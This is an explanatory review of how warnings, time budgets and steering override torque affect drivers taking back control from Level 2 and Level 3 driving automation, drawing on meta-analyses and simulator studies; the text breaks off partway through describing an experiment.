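# How warnings and override torque affect driver takeover in automated driving

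## Who is driving, and how control changes hands

Driving automation is the hardware and software that steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches of a journey. In cars on sale, it works only within limits, and the driver has to take back control when it reaches a limit or makes a mistake. Researchers call this a takeover. Some takeovers are leisurely, as when a driver steers off the motorway at the usual exit. In urgent ones, the driver has only a moment to notice that the car is leaving its lane, reach for the wheel and turn it against a motor that is turning it the other way. The outcome in these cases depends on the driver's skill and attention, but also on design choices, such as whether the car gives a warning and how hard the driver must turn the wheel to override the automation.

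### What the driver must do at Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe Levels 1 to 3 in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, a literature review for the American road-safety charity AAA Foundation. At Level 1, the car has a single aid, such as lane keeping assistance or adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Level 2 combines the two, so the car controls both steering and speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take over quickly. At Level 3, the driver is sometimes not responsible for watching the road.

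The driver's duties therefore distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, however smoothly the car drives. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rulebook for approving Level 2 systems, explains that only a system at Level 3 or above can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions for which its makers designed it. A Level 2 system may fail to recognise something in the road at any time, and the driver is there to respond when it does.

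Whether the driver is holding the wheel is a poor guide to the level of automation. Some Level 2 systems let the driver let go on certain roads, but the driver must still watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, but must stay fit to drive and take back control when the car issues a takeover request, which UN rules call a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing or stopping by itself.

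Human-factors researchers describe the same difference in terms of a control loop. Mehrotra and colleagues call a driver who steers and watches the road "in the loop", one who only watches "on the loop", and one who does neither "out of the loop". Drivers are allowed to be out of the loop at Level 3 but not at Level 2, though it happens there too. The review cites a 2019 study by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich in which some drivers were 50% more likely to take up a secondary task with Level 2 automation running than without it. UNECE expects the problem to grow as the technology improves, because drivers who rarely see an error have less and less reason to look for one.

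### What is on sale in late 2026

Level 2 is now common in new cars. In China, the largest car market, 70.5% of new passenger cars in 2026 had it, according to government figures in Gasgoo's trade-press report *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). By August, about 61 million cars there had some form of Level 2, and roughly 15 million of them could also follow a navigation route, changing lanes and taking ramps. Owners do not necessarily use these features. An executive of the carmaker Changan said the city version of route-following was on 20.9% of cars, but its actual use was under 6.3%.

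For a driver who may have to intervene, the most useful distinction between these products is whether the hands must stay on the wheel. The most common kind keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but requires hands on the wheel. Hands-free highway systems, of which General Motors' Super Cruise is the best known in America, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. Point-to-point systems also handle city streets, junctions and turns under the driver's supervision. Mercedes is selling both of the newer kinds, DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Its point-to-point system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, still requires hands on the wheel, while its highway system allows hands-free driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The technology is already available in China and will reach selected Californian customers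 in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027.

Makers often label such products "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which are not SAE levels. Product names can mislead more seriously. Tesla still calls its point-to-point system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany objected (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla aims to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi service zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

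By contrast, carmakers have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes won German approval for its Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a system that worked at up to 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, on congested stretches of mapped motorway. Few people used it much, and Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later the revised EQS. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the revised 7 Series either. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW blames weak demand and is continuing development. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in 2025 and shelved it before any customer could buy it, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

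China is still expanding Level 3 from a small base. In December 2025, the government approved the first two Level 3 models, the Arcfox Alpha S and the Deepal SL03, for trials on set roads in Beijing and Chongqing (轮胎上的印迹, 2026, *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布*). Appointed fleet operators run the cars and private buyers cannot have them, according to *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), a machine-written digest that deserves some caution. *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that only a handful of models and companies had formal Level 3 access by November 2026. Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and hopes to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming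 to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). For now, the person who has to correct an automated car is nearly always a Level 2 driver, who should have been watching all along.

### The channels between car and driver

Drivers get information from displays, sounds, vibration and the feel of the steering. A display can show details such as whether lane centering is on and which lines the camera has found, but the driver has to be looking at it. Drivers can hear a chime or a spoken message wherever they are looking. They can feel vibration in the seat or steering wheel only while touching it. Steering feel comes from the electric motor that turns the steering. Drivers with their hands on the wheel can feel the motor's torque, or turning effort, and follow what the automation is doing from moment to moment. The car's movement is also a cue, though it isn't designed as one.

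UNECE classifies the messages a Level 2 car gives by the response they call for. The driver satisfies a hands-on request by holding the wheel and an eyes-on request by looking back at the road. A direct control alert is an instruction to immediately resume steering, or both steering and speed control, without assistance.

The car monitors the driver to decide when to give such messages. A camera tracks the driver's gaze and head posture, and sensors in the steering system detect the hands by the slight torque they apply to the wheel or by their touch on the rim. UNECE concedes that present monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road, so a driver who is lost in thought passes these checks if their eyes are forward and their hands are on the wheel.

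The driver controls the car through the steering wheel, the pedals, and the buttons or stalks that turn the automation on and off. An override is any steering, braking or accelerator input that takes priority over the automation. Under the UN rules, its effect depends on which control the driver uses. If the driver brakes harder than the car was braking, speed control stops and stays off until the driver deliberately restarts it. If the driver presses the accelerator, speed control resumes when the pedal is released. Steering overrides the lane centering, but the system may stay on while the driver makes a small correction, such as steering around a pothole. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes a car that lets drivers make such corrections to help the automation through awkward spots.

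The same turn of the wheel may adjust the automation in one car and switch it off in another. Unlike most of the other controls, the wheel also lets the driver feel the motor's torque through the same rim on which sensors measure the driver's torque. A torque conflict occurs when the driver and the motor push in opposite directions. The override torque, measured in newton metres (Nm), is the torque the driver must apply before the automation yields or switches off.

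### Four ways control changes hands

In a **requested takeover**, the car detects that it is near a limit or that a part has failed and issues a takeover request, and the driver resumes control. Level 3 journeys normally end this way. At Level 2, the direct control alert is also a takeover request. The driver may be far from ready but has a clear signal to act on.

In a **silent failure**, the automation steers or brakes wrongly, or fails to act when it should, without warning, and the driver must detect the error. Any system can fail this way because a car can warn only of conditions that its sensors and software register. UNECE acknowledges this for Level 2 by requiring manufacturers to list the limits their system cannot detect and to justify why these do not make it unsafe. That justification usually relies partly on the driver, which is not possible at Level 3 because the driver may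 be looking at a phone.

Many takeovers are not caused by failure. In a **takeover by choice**, the driver wants a different lane position, distrusts the car's handling of a lorry alongside, or prefers to drive. The driver decides before acting, and usually has eyes on the road and hands in place before the automation disengages. In practice, these takeovers are hard to distinguish from responses to silent failure, because a driver who sees an error coming and steers early may leave the same trace in the car's records as one who took over out of boredom.

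In an **accidental disengagement**, the driver unintentionally switches off automation that was working. A driver who twists round to the back seat may lean on the wheel hard enough to override the lane centering, or may catch the brake pedal with a foot. Unless a sound or display makes the change clear, nobody is then steering. This is a case of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about whether the automation is on or what it is doing. As one safeguard, UNECE suggests keeping the steering assistance running while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A stiffer wheel would also help prevent accidental overrides, but the same resistance would hinder a driver who urgently needs to steer.

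### A car leaving its lane at 110 km/h

In this example, Level 2 automation is steering a car along a motorway at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s). The side of the car is 0.8 m from the lane line, about the gap for a 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane. The automation then begins to steer out of the lane.

Suppose first that the software detects a fault, perhaps because the camera image and the map no longer match. A chime sounds, a red message appears and the wheel vibrates. The driver looks up from the touchscreen and grips the wheel. The warning doesn't indicate which way to steer, so the driver must still find the lane line, judge how fast the car is approaching it and steer back by the right amount. If the motor is still steering towards the line, the driver must also overcome its torque.

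Suppose the software mistakes a repair seam in the asphalt for the lane line and follows it. By its measurements, the car is perfectly centred. The display still shows the automation as active, and no chime sounds. The driver can notice only the real line getting closer, a small rotation of the wheel and perhaps a faint sideways pull. Each of these could also come from a deliberate manoeuvre, such as moving away from a lorry, and the driver has to rule that out before correcting it. A lane departure warning is little help. UNECE requires a Level 2 car that has reached its limits to warn the driver when a front tyre starts to cross the line, but by then the 0.8 m is gone, and software that has the line in the wrong place may not give a warning even then.

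The time budget runs from the request, or the first sign of the error, to the moment when the driver can no longer keep the car in its lane. It is shorter when the automation steers more sharply. In a hands-on system, the driver's grip may already be resisting the motor before the driver understands what is happening. In a hands-free system, the driver's hands start from the lap or the armrest, and the car travels 30.6 m for every second they take to reach the wheel.

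## Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time measures how soon a driver acts, and takeover quality measures how safely and steadily they drive afterward. A driver whose car is drifting out of its lane needs to do well on both. Faster takeovers are often less safe and steady, because people act fastest when they have the least time, which is also when they brake and swerve hardest. Researchers have published far more takeover times than measures of quality, and they have not all timed the same thing.

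### Where the clock stops

In a takeover, a distracted driver looks at the road, works out what is happening there, and moves their hands and feet to the controls. The driver then makes a first deliberate steering or braking input, and some seconds later has the car under steady control again. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, catalogued the measures in 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers. The time measures all start at the takeover request but end at different points in these stages.

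| Stage | Time measures that end there | What the driver may not have done yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes to the road | Gaze reaction time (eyes leave the other task), road fixation time (eyes settle on the road) | Made sense of the scene |
| Understanding the scene | No direct measure; the first glance at a side mirror serves as a sign of it | Reached the controls |
| Hands and feet to the controls | Hands-on time, foot-on-pedal time | Decided what to do |
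| First input | Takeover time in the strict sense, time until the automation switches off | Steered or braked by the right amount |
| Stable driving | Time to complete a lane change | |

The stages can overlap. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (*The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*) describe a model in which drivers get their hands ready while they are still making sense of the scene. As support, they cite an experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (*Is take-over time all that matters?*, 2016), in which drivers' hands reached the wheel just as soon whether they had been dealing with email, news or a video, or had no task. A short hands-on time is therefore weak evidence that a driver knows what to do next.

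The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that researchers interpret "start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the interval at the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel, and others at the first conscious steering or braking input.

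Even researchers who agree to measure takeover time up to the driver's first input disagree about how large that input must be. Cao and colleagues list ten end points, from 0.25° to 10° of steering. The most common is 2° of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. Gold, Damböck and colleagues chose it in *Take over!* (2013) to separate deliberate manoeuvres from small stabilising movements. If a driver turns the wheel at a steady 10° per second, it passes 0.25° almost at once and 10° after a full second. The same response therefore gets two takeover times nearly a second apart, and few design changes make that much difference.

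Measures that end at different stages can rank two situations in opposite orders. *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction* (Yan, Pichen and colleagues, 2024) pooled 38 papers on Level 3 takeovers for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. It compared static hazards, such as roadworks, with moving ones, such as a braking car ahead. Drivers took longer to put their hands on the wheel for moving hazards (2.31 s against 1.80 s), but their takeover time was slightly shorter (2.32 s against 2.49 s). Not every paper reported both measures, so the averages come from partly different groups of drivers.

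Silent failures come with no takeover request, so takeover time has to be measured from something else. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found that researchers then start timing when the hazard comes into view or when the automation begins to behave oddly. An angle threshold is also hard to use when the error is in the steering, because the motor itself may turn the wheel by more than 2°, and a driver pushing hard against it may barely move the wheel.

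### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Lane deviation is how far the car strays from its place in the lane. Researchers sometimes report the greatest distance from the lane centre, but more often they report the standard deviation of lane position, which 19 of the 71 papers in Cao and colleagues' review used. The standard deviation measures how much the car's position varies around its own average. Because a lower value counts as better, a car that runs steadily with two wheels on the line scores well, while one whose driver properly changes lane to avoid a wreck scores badly.

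Peak acceleration measures how violent the manoeuvre was. Longitudinal acceleration comes from braking or speeding up, and lateral acceleration from steering. Both use the same limited tyre grip, so Gold and colleagues combined them as √(a²lat + a²long) and took the maximum after the takeover request. A high value means the car was closer to sliding. It doesn't show whether a gentler manoeuvre was possible, and a driver who fails to respond will have a very low value until the impact.

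Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, it is 2 s. Researchers usually report the minimum during the manoeuvre, and a larger minimum suggests a safer takeover. However, Liang and colleagues note that abrupt braking can also produce a large minimum, and the calculation doesn't account for the driver behind, who then has to brake too. For a car drifting out of its lane with nothing ahead, the appropriate measure is time to lane crossing, which is the time left before the car crosses the lane boundary. Only two of the 71 papers used it, while 17 used minimum time to collision, so there is much less evidence about steering errors than about obstacles.

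Crash rate is the easiest measure to interpret, but Goodridge and colleagues describe it as all-or-nothing. A near miss counts the same as a perfect takeover. Crash rate also depends on where the experimenter places the traffic. A driver who swerves into the next lane without looking doesn't crash if that lane is empty.

The last common group of measures describes steering variability. It includes the standard deviation of the wheel angle, the number of steering reversals, and steering entropy, which runs from 0 for predictable steering to 1 for random steering. Many reversals suggest that the driver is overcorrecting, but smooth steering does not always mean good control, because a driver who freezes also steers very smoothly. The number of reversals also depends on the smallest movement the researcher counts. If the steering motor is still active, the wheel angle reflects its torque as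 well as the driver's.

### Less time makes drivers faster and rougher

In the classic demonstration, Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a motion-based simulator, in a car that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The drivers did a visual search task and had been told that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. Then the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and at the same moment a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers were 5 s from the crash and half were 7 s from it. They could stop or steer into the free middle lane. Another group met the same crash while driving manually, without a warning.

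These budgets run to the moment of impact, so drivers had to act sooner to avoid the crash. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² needs about 62 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 s at constant speed. With a 5 s budget, a driver therefore had to start braking within about 3.1 s to stop in time.

Drivers given 5 s to take over braked after 2.06 s on average and steered after 2.27 s. Those given 7 s braked after 3.10 s and steered after 3.65 s. The 5 s group used the brake more and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks. Under the time pressure, three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved to the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

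Among the 28 drivers whom Gold and colleagues analysed, peak acceleration during takeover averaged 6.81 m/s² with a 5 s time budget and 5.67 m/s² with 7 s, but this difference was not statistically significant. The contrast with manual driving was much clearer, as manual drivers averaged 2.89 m/s² with 5 s and 1.78 m/s² with 7 s. Drivers taking over with 7 s had more time left after their first input than manual drivers with 5 s but still manoeuvred more violently, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been out of the loop.

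Goodridge and colleagues tested the effect again in a simulated hands-free Level 2 car. Their 37 drivers followed another car at 70 mph (113 km/h) with a gap of 25 m. When the takeover request sounded, the car ahead braked at either 5.55 or 2 m/s², so a driver who did nothing would hit it after 3 s or 5 s respectively (√(2 × gap ÷ deceleration)). Drivers braked after 1.16 s in the 3 s condition and 1.28 s in the 5 s condition. Over the next 30 s, their mean deceleration was 3.22 m/s² in the 3 s condition and 1.70 m/s² in the 5 s condition, and the standard deviation of lane position was 0.36 m and 0.25 m respectively.

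Some of that harder braking was necessary because the car ahead was slowing nearly three times as hard. The wandering is better evidence of a rough takeover, although some drivers changed lanes to get out of the way. Yan and colleagues' comparison of hazards fits the same pattern. Drivers facing moving hazards took over slightly faster, but they braked harder (a peak of 6.1 against 4.4 m/s²) and came closer to a collision (2.39 s to spare against 3.29 s).

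A short takeover time partly reflects the urgency of the situation. If engineers judged a system by takeover time alone, they could improve its score by issuing the request later. A review by Soares and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on takeover time alone. They grouped experiments with similar conditions, and two groups had nearly the same mean takeover time, about 2.6 s, but mean crash rates of 15.4% and 1.7%. More of the experiments in the first group required drivers to do another task, which may explain the gap. Only 22 of the 150 mean takeover times in the review came with a crash rate, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

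### An invented example: the faster driver does worse

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 110 km/h with 0.8 m between its side and the lane line. If it is hands-free and starts to drift left at 0.3 m/s, it will reach the line in 2.7 s. We assume that a chime sounds as the drift begins and, for simplicity, that the automation disengages at the driver's first input and steering takes effect at once.

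After 1.0 s, before she has taken in the scene, Mara grabs the wheel and steers hard to the right, accelerating the car sideways at 3 m/s² for 0.6 s. This brings the car almost back to the lane centre, but it's now moving right at 1.5 m/s. She needs 0.4 s to realise this, and the car moves another 0.6 m in that time. Even with equally hard steering to the left, it travels another 0.38 m before the sideways movement stops, leaving it 0.24 m over the right-hand line.

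Jonas looks at the road first and steers after 1.8 s, when the car has drifted 0.54 m. His gentle correction of 0.5 m/s² stops the drift after another 0.09 m, with the car 0.17 m from the line, and he eases it back to the centre.

| | Mara | Jonas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover time | 1.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Greatest distance from lane centre | 1.04 m | 0.63 m |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
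| Crossed a lane line | Yes | No |

Jonas could have made the same gentle correction as late as 2.4 s. After that he would have had to steer harder, and eventually no correction would have kept the car in its lane. Takeover time matters because the driver has to act before such a limit. Jonas did, and the extra 0.8 s did him more good than harm because he used it to find out what to do.

### What lengthens and shortens takeover time

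*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It covers 520 mean times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Zhang and colleagues analysed them in three ways because each method has a different weakness.

The first analysis compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a handheld device. Since the rest of the experiment stays the same, a difference can be attributed to the device. However, few studies test any one factor, so each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies.

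The next analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across all the studies. This uses far more data but can mislead. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering appeared to respond faster (2.66 s) than drivers who only had to keep the car in its lane (3.43 s), probably because experimenters usually put the harder choice in a more urgent situation.

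The third method, a linear mixed-effects model, combines the other two. It estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant and allows every study its own general level:

ln(takeover time) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + study effect + residual

Each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. Because the model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, each condition multiplies the time. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a visual task and no traffic nearby, the model predicts 2.15 s. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is 1.26, so holding a phone or tablet raises the prediction to 2.71 s. If the situation is not urgent, the prediction rises from 2.15 to 3.43 s.

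Urgency and handheld devices had major effects on takeover time under all three methods. Within studies, drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 s longer on average, and drivers with a device in their hands took 1.33 s longer. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 s, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the arms. Practice made drivers 1.00 s faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the experiments tested each driver in several conditions, so their averages probably underestimate how long a driver would take in a first real emergency after months of uneventful driving. Age had no consistent effect. Requests that drivers could hear or feel led to faster takeovers than purely visual ones.

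The scope of the data seriously limits what they can show about the steering errors at issue here. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, which is the most common arrangement in cars on sale. Only 62 of the 520 mean takeover times came from Level 2 automation, and only 34 from takeovers without a request. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of just 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, though the drivers and situations may have differed from those in the simulator studies as much as the setting did.

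### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Summala's (2000) distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with 3 s left act about as fast as they can, while those with 10 s have no reason to and use the time to check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and decide what to do. The same distinction may explain why older drivers, whose simple reactions are slower, were not consistently slower to take over. Takeover times often reflect what drivers choose to do in the time available, and older drivers may choose to act sooner.

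Part of the effect is also an artefact of measurement. A driver who needs 5 s to take over but has only 4 s until impact will crash, and researchers usually leave that driver out of the mean takeover time. Short time budgets therefore exclude slow responses and lower the average, even if no driver responds faster.

Drivers given a longer time budget use only part of the extra time before they take over. Goodridge and colleagues cite two pooled estimates, in which each additional second of budget lengthens takeover time by 0.27 or 0.33 s, leaving about 0.7 s for the manoeuvre itself. Gold and colleagues found a similar split. Their drivers made their first input at 2.10 s with the 5 s budget and at 2.89 s with the 7 s budget, so they took about 0.8 s longer to act and had about 1.2 s more to steer or brake.

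### How long the budget should be

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers need to take over. The time budgets recommended in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 s. Longer budgets did not always lengthen takeover time. In one experiment, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 s with a 3 s budget to 2.98 s with 7 s and 3.47 s with 11 s, then fell to 3.08 s with 15 s. In another, it hardly differed between budgets of 4 and 7 s.

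Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need, then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the recommended time budget minus the observed takeover time, and it covers the manoeuvre itself and any error in the prediction. It averages 6.00 s, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 s. The 6 s mean reflects current recommendations, not a measured human need, and it depends heavily on which budgets researchers tested. In all five tabulated experiments that compared just two budgets, the researchers favoured at least the longer one, and a still longer option might have done better.

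The review also proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U. They improve as the time budget grows past the time the driver needs, level off, and then slowly decline. The improvement has good support, and in one experiment the probability of a crash settled near zero once budgets exceeded 10 s. The decline is less certain and is based mainly on comfort and efficiency, and on the concern that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. However, older drivers in another experiment preferred 45 s to 15 s. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis and have not fitted it to data.

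An adaptive time budget can help only if the car detects early enough that the driver must take over. At Level 3, longer-range sensors can allow earlier detection. In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so an adaptive budget cannot help.

### Why a mean is the wrong number for safety

Takeover times are skewed to the right. Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. Crashes come from these slower drivers, so a time budget based on the mean can be too short for them.

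A warning design with a longer mean takeover time can still leave fewer drivers without a timely response if takeover times vary less. Suppose two designs each give drivers 7 s to take over. The mean takeover time is 3.0 s with design A and 3.3 s with design B, and the standard deviations are 1.5 s and 0.8 s. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed response times, about 2.1% of drivers would not respond within 7 s with design A, compared with about 0.05% with design B.

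The mean takeover time carries some information about slow drivers, because conditions that lengthen it usually also make takeover times vary more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation across 397 results, which leaves about a third of the variation in spread unexplained. A standard deviation from 20 or 30 alert volunteers also cannot be used to estimate how often drivers will be asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget.

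Takeover data may leave out the slowest drivers. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues note that published means exclude such drivers. Goodridge and colleagues also removed collisions as invalid responses before calculating how quickly and how well drivers took over.

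## What makes a takeover warning clear

A takeover warning can alert drivers who would otherwise notice the problem too late, and it can help drivers choose the right manoeuvre once they have noticed it. Designs that do one of these well often do little for the other, so clarity is easier to judge by asking separately whether the driver notices the warning, knows that it calls for action, knows which action to take, and knows how soon to take it.

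A driver needs to both notice a takeover warning and understand it. For example, a driver in a hands-free Level 2 car is typing on the touchscreen at 110 km/h as the road bends left. The software detects that it is losing the lane lines and will soon stop steering. If the only warning is an amber icon behind the wheel, she misses it because she is looking elsewhere. If a chime sounds, she hears it at once but keeps typing, because the same chime signalled low washer fluid that morning and she doesn't understand that she needs to steer.

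A distinctive alarm with the words "Take over" would bring a driver's hands to the wheel, but she might not know whether to steer, brake or just hold on. A hands-on request and a direct control alert call for different responses but may sound alike. A voice saying "Steer left" would tell her what to do, but not whether she has one second or ten. She may swerve without looking if she assumes she has one second, or leave the lane while checking her mirrors if she assumes she has ten.

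The time until a driver looks up or touches the wheel mostly shows whether the driver noticed the warning. Unsafe lane changes and needless braking show whether the driver knew which action to take. Hardly any experiments measure how much time drivers think they have to respond.

### Sight, sound and vibration

*Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviews 25 simulator experiments on Level 3 and Level 4 automation. Several compared warnings delivered through different senses. The table gives mean times in seconds, and a dash means the experiment did not include that warning.

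| Driver's other task, and what was timed | Visual only | Sound only | Vibration only | Sound and visual | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, calling or watching; first steering or braking | 2.29 | 1.54 | 1.47 | – | – |
| Tablet game; button press | 6.91 | 2.24 | 2.85 | 2.12 | 2.21 |
| Watching video; hands on wheel | 1.84 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Reading; hands on wheel | 6.19 | – | – | 2.29 | – |
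| Task not stated; first steering or braking | 9.46 | – | – | 3.84 | 5.64 |
| Tablet game; first steering or braking | – | 3.24 | – | 4.61 | – |

Visual warnings were the slowest in all five experiments that tested them alone, which agrees with the larger synthesis by Zhang and colleagues.

The means of 6.19 s and 2.29 s come from *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, by Naujoks, Mai and Neukum. In the experiment, 16 drivers read a news magazine in a simulated hands-free car in 50 km/h traffic. When the lane markings ended or changed, or partway round a bend, a hands-on-wheel symbol flashed on the centre console. Half the drivers also heard a one-second tone. The gap between the means comes mostly from the slowest drivers. The median time to reach the wheel was nearly the same without the tone (2.04 s) as with it (1.99 s), but the 95th percentile was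 20.95 s without the tone and 5.57 s with it.

The tone also improved lane keeping. In the 30 s after the request, the car's maximum distance from the lane centre averaged 0.84 m with the symbol alone and 0.43 m with the tone. Two drivers ended up in the next lane in the bend because they took over too late. The two groups had only 21 and 22 usable takeovers, so the percentiles are based on very few drivers. Naujoks and colleagues also caution that a better placed display might have done better.

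Adding another channel to a warning that already includes sound or vibration does not reliably help. Drivers watching a video reached the wheel about 0.3 s sooner when a picture accompanied the sound, but in the last experiment in the table, the picture made drivers 1.4 s slower. A second channel can still help if the driver is playing loud music or has their hands off a vibrating wheel.

The main synthesis on vibration and other haptic cues (those that drivers feel) is *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of response times in 19 studies. Haptic requests generally beat visual ones, particularly when the driver's other task was also visual. Cues to the hands often produced faster responses than cues through the seat, depending on the circumstances. Requests that combined senses could improve on haptic cues alone. Lan's doctoral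 thesis from the same university, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance* (2025), also analysed 19 studies but ranked haptic feedback to the hand above feedback that combined senses. Both analyses found an advantage over purely visual requests, but because they disagree on whether combined cues are better than haptic cues alone, engineers should not base a design on either ranking.

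The position of a visual warning may matter little if there is also a sound. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues review, drivers playing on a smartphone took over after 3.78 s when the request came as a sound and a dashboard message, and after 3.44 s when it also appeared on the phone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Head-up displays project information into the driver's view of the road, but a driver looking down at a phone will not see a warning there. *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display* (Niu, Gao and Shi, 2024) describes the effectiveness of warnings on these displays as still controversial.

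### Where the 64.7% comes from

Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 takeovers and found the largest published effect for alerts, which were associated with a 64.7% shorter takeover time. Head-up displays were associated with a 14.8% shorter time. Takeover time was 1.8% longer for each extra second of time budget and 36.7% longer in urgent takeovers.

The first figure looks like the result of a trial in which some drivers got an alert and others did not. It is actually a regression coefficient. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, sets out the model, which predicts mean takeover time in seconds from the features of each experiment. In shortened form it is:

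mean takeover time = 3.080 − 4.081 × (driver alert) + 2.318 × (urgent takeover) − 0.934 × (head-up display) + 0.111 × (time budget) + …

Dividing 4.081 s by 6.31 s gives 64.7%. The other percentages also equal their coefficients divided by 6.31 s, so 6.31 s is presumably the average takeover time in the data. The comparison is then between experimental conditions with and without an alert, across studies with different drivers, roads and tasks. It is also not certain that the label refers to an alert, because the accompanying text lists "driver alertness", which is something different, among the influences on takeover time.

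The urgency coefficient is another reason for caution. It implies that drivers take longer to take over when the situation is urgent, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Such a strong conflict with the rest of the literature suggests that the regression has not fully separated the effects of the different factors. Studies without alerts are also likely to be studies of silent failure, in which drivers first have to notice that something is wrong.

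Alerts may well help a great deal. The 64.7% figure is relevant to whether to warn the driver at all, but it is a poor forecast of what a new alert would do in a particular car, and it doesn't help in choosing between two alerts.

### Showing the driver what to do

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (2019), tested the third question directly. Their 25 drivers sat in a fixed simulator and played Angry Birds on a tablet while the car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane. When the car was 12 s from hitting a slow vehicle, the seat vibrated to request a takeover. A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. In half the takeovers the group was about 165 m behind, or roughly 15 s away, so the driver had time to change lanes ahead of it. In the other half it was about 50 m behind, or 4.5 s away, and the driver had to brake and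 let it pass.

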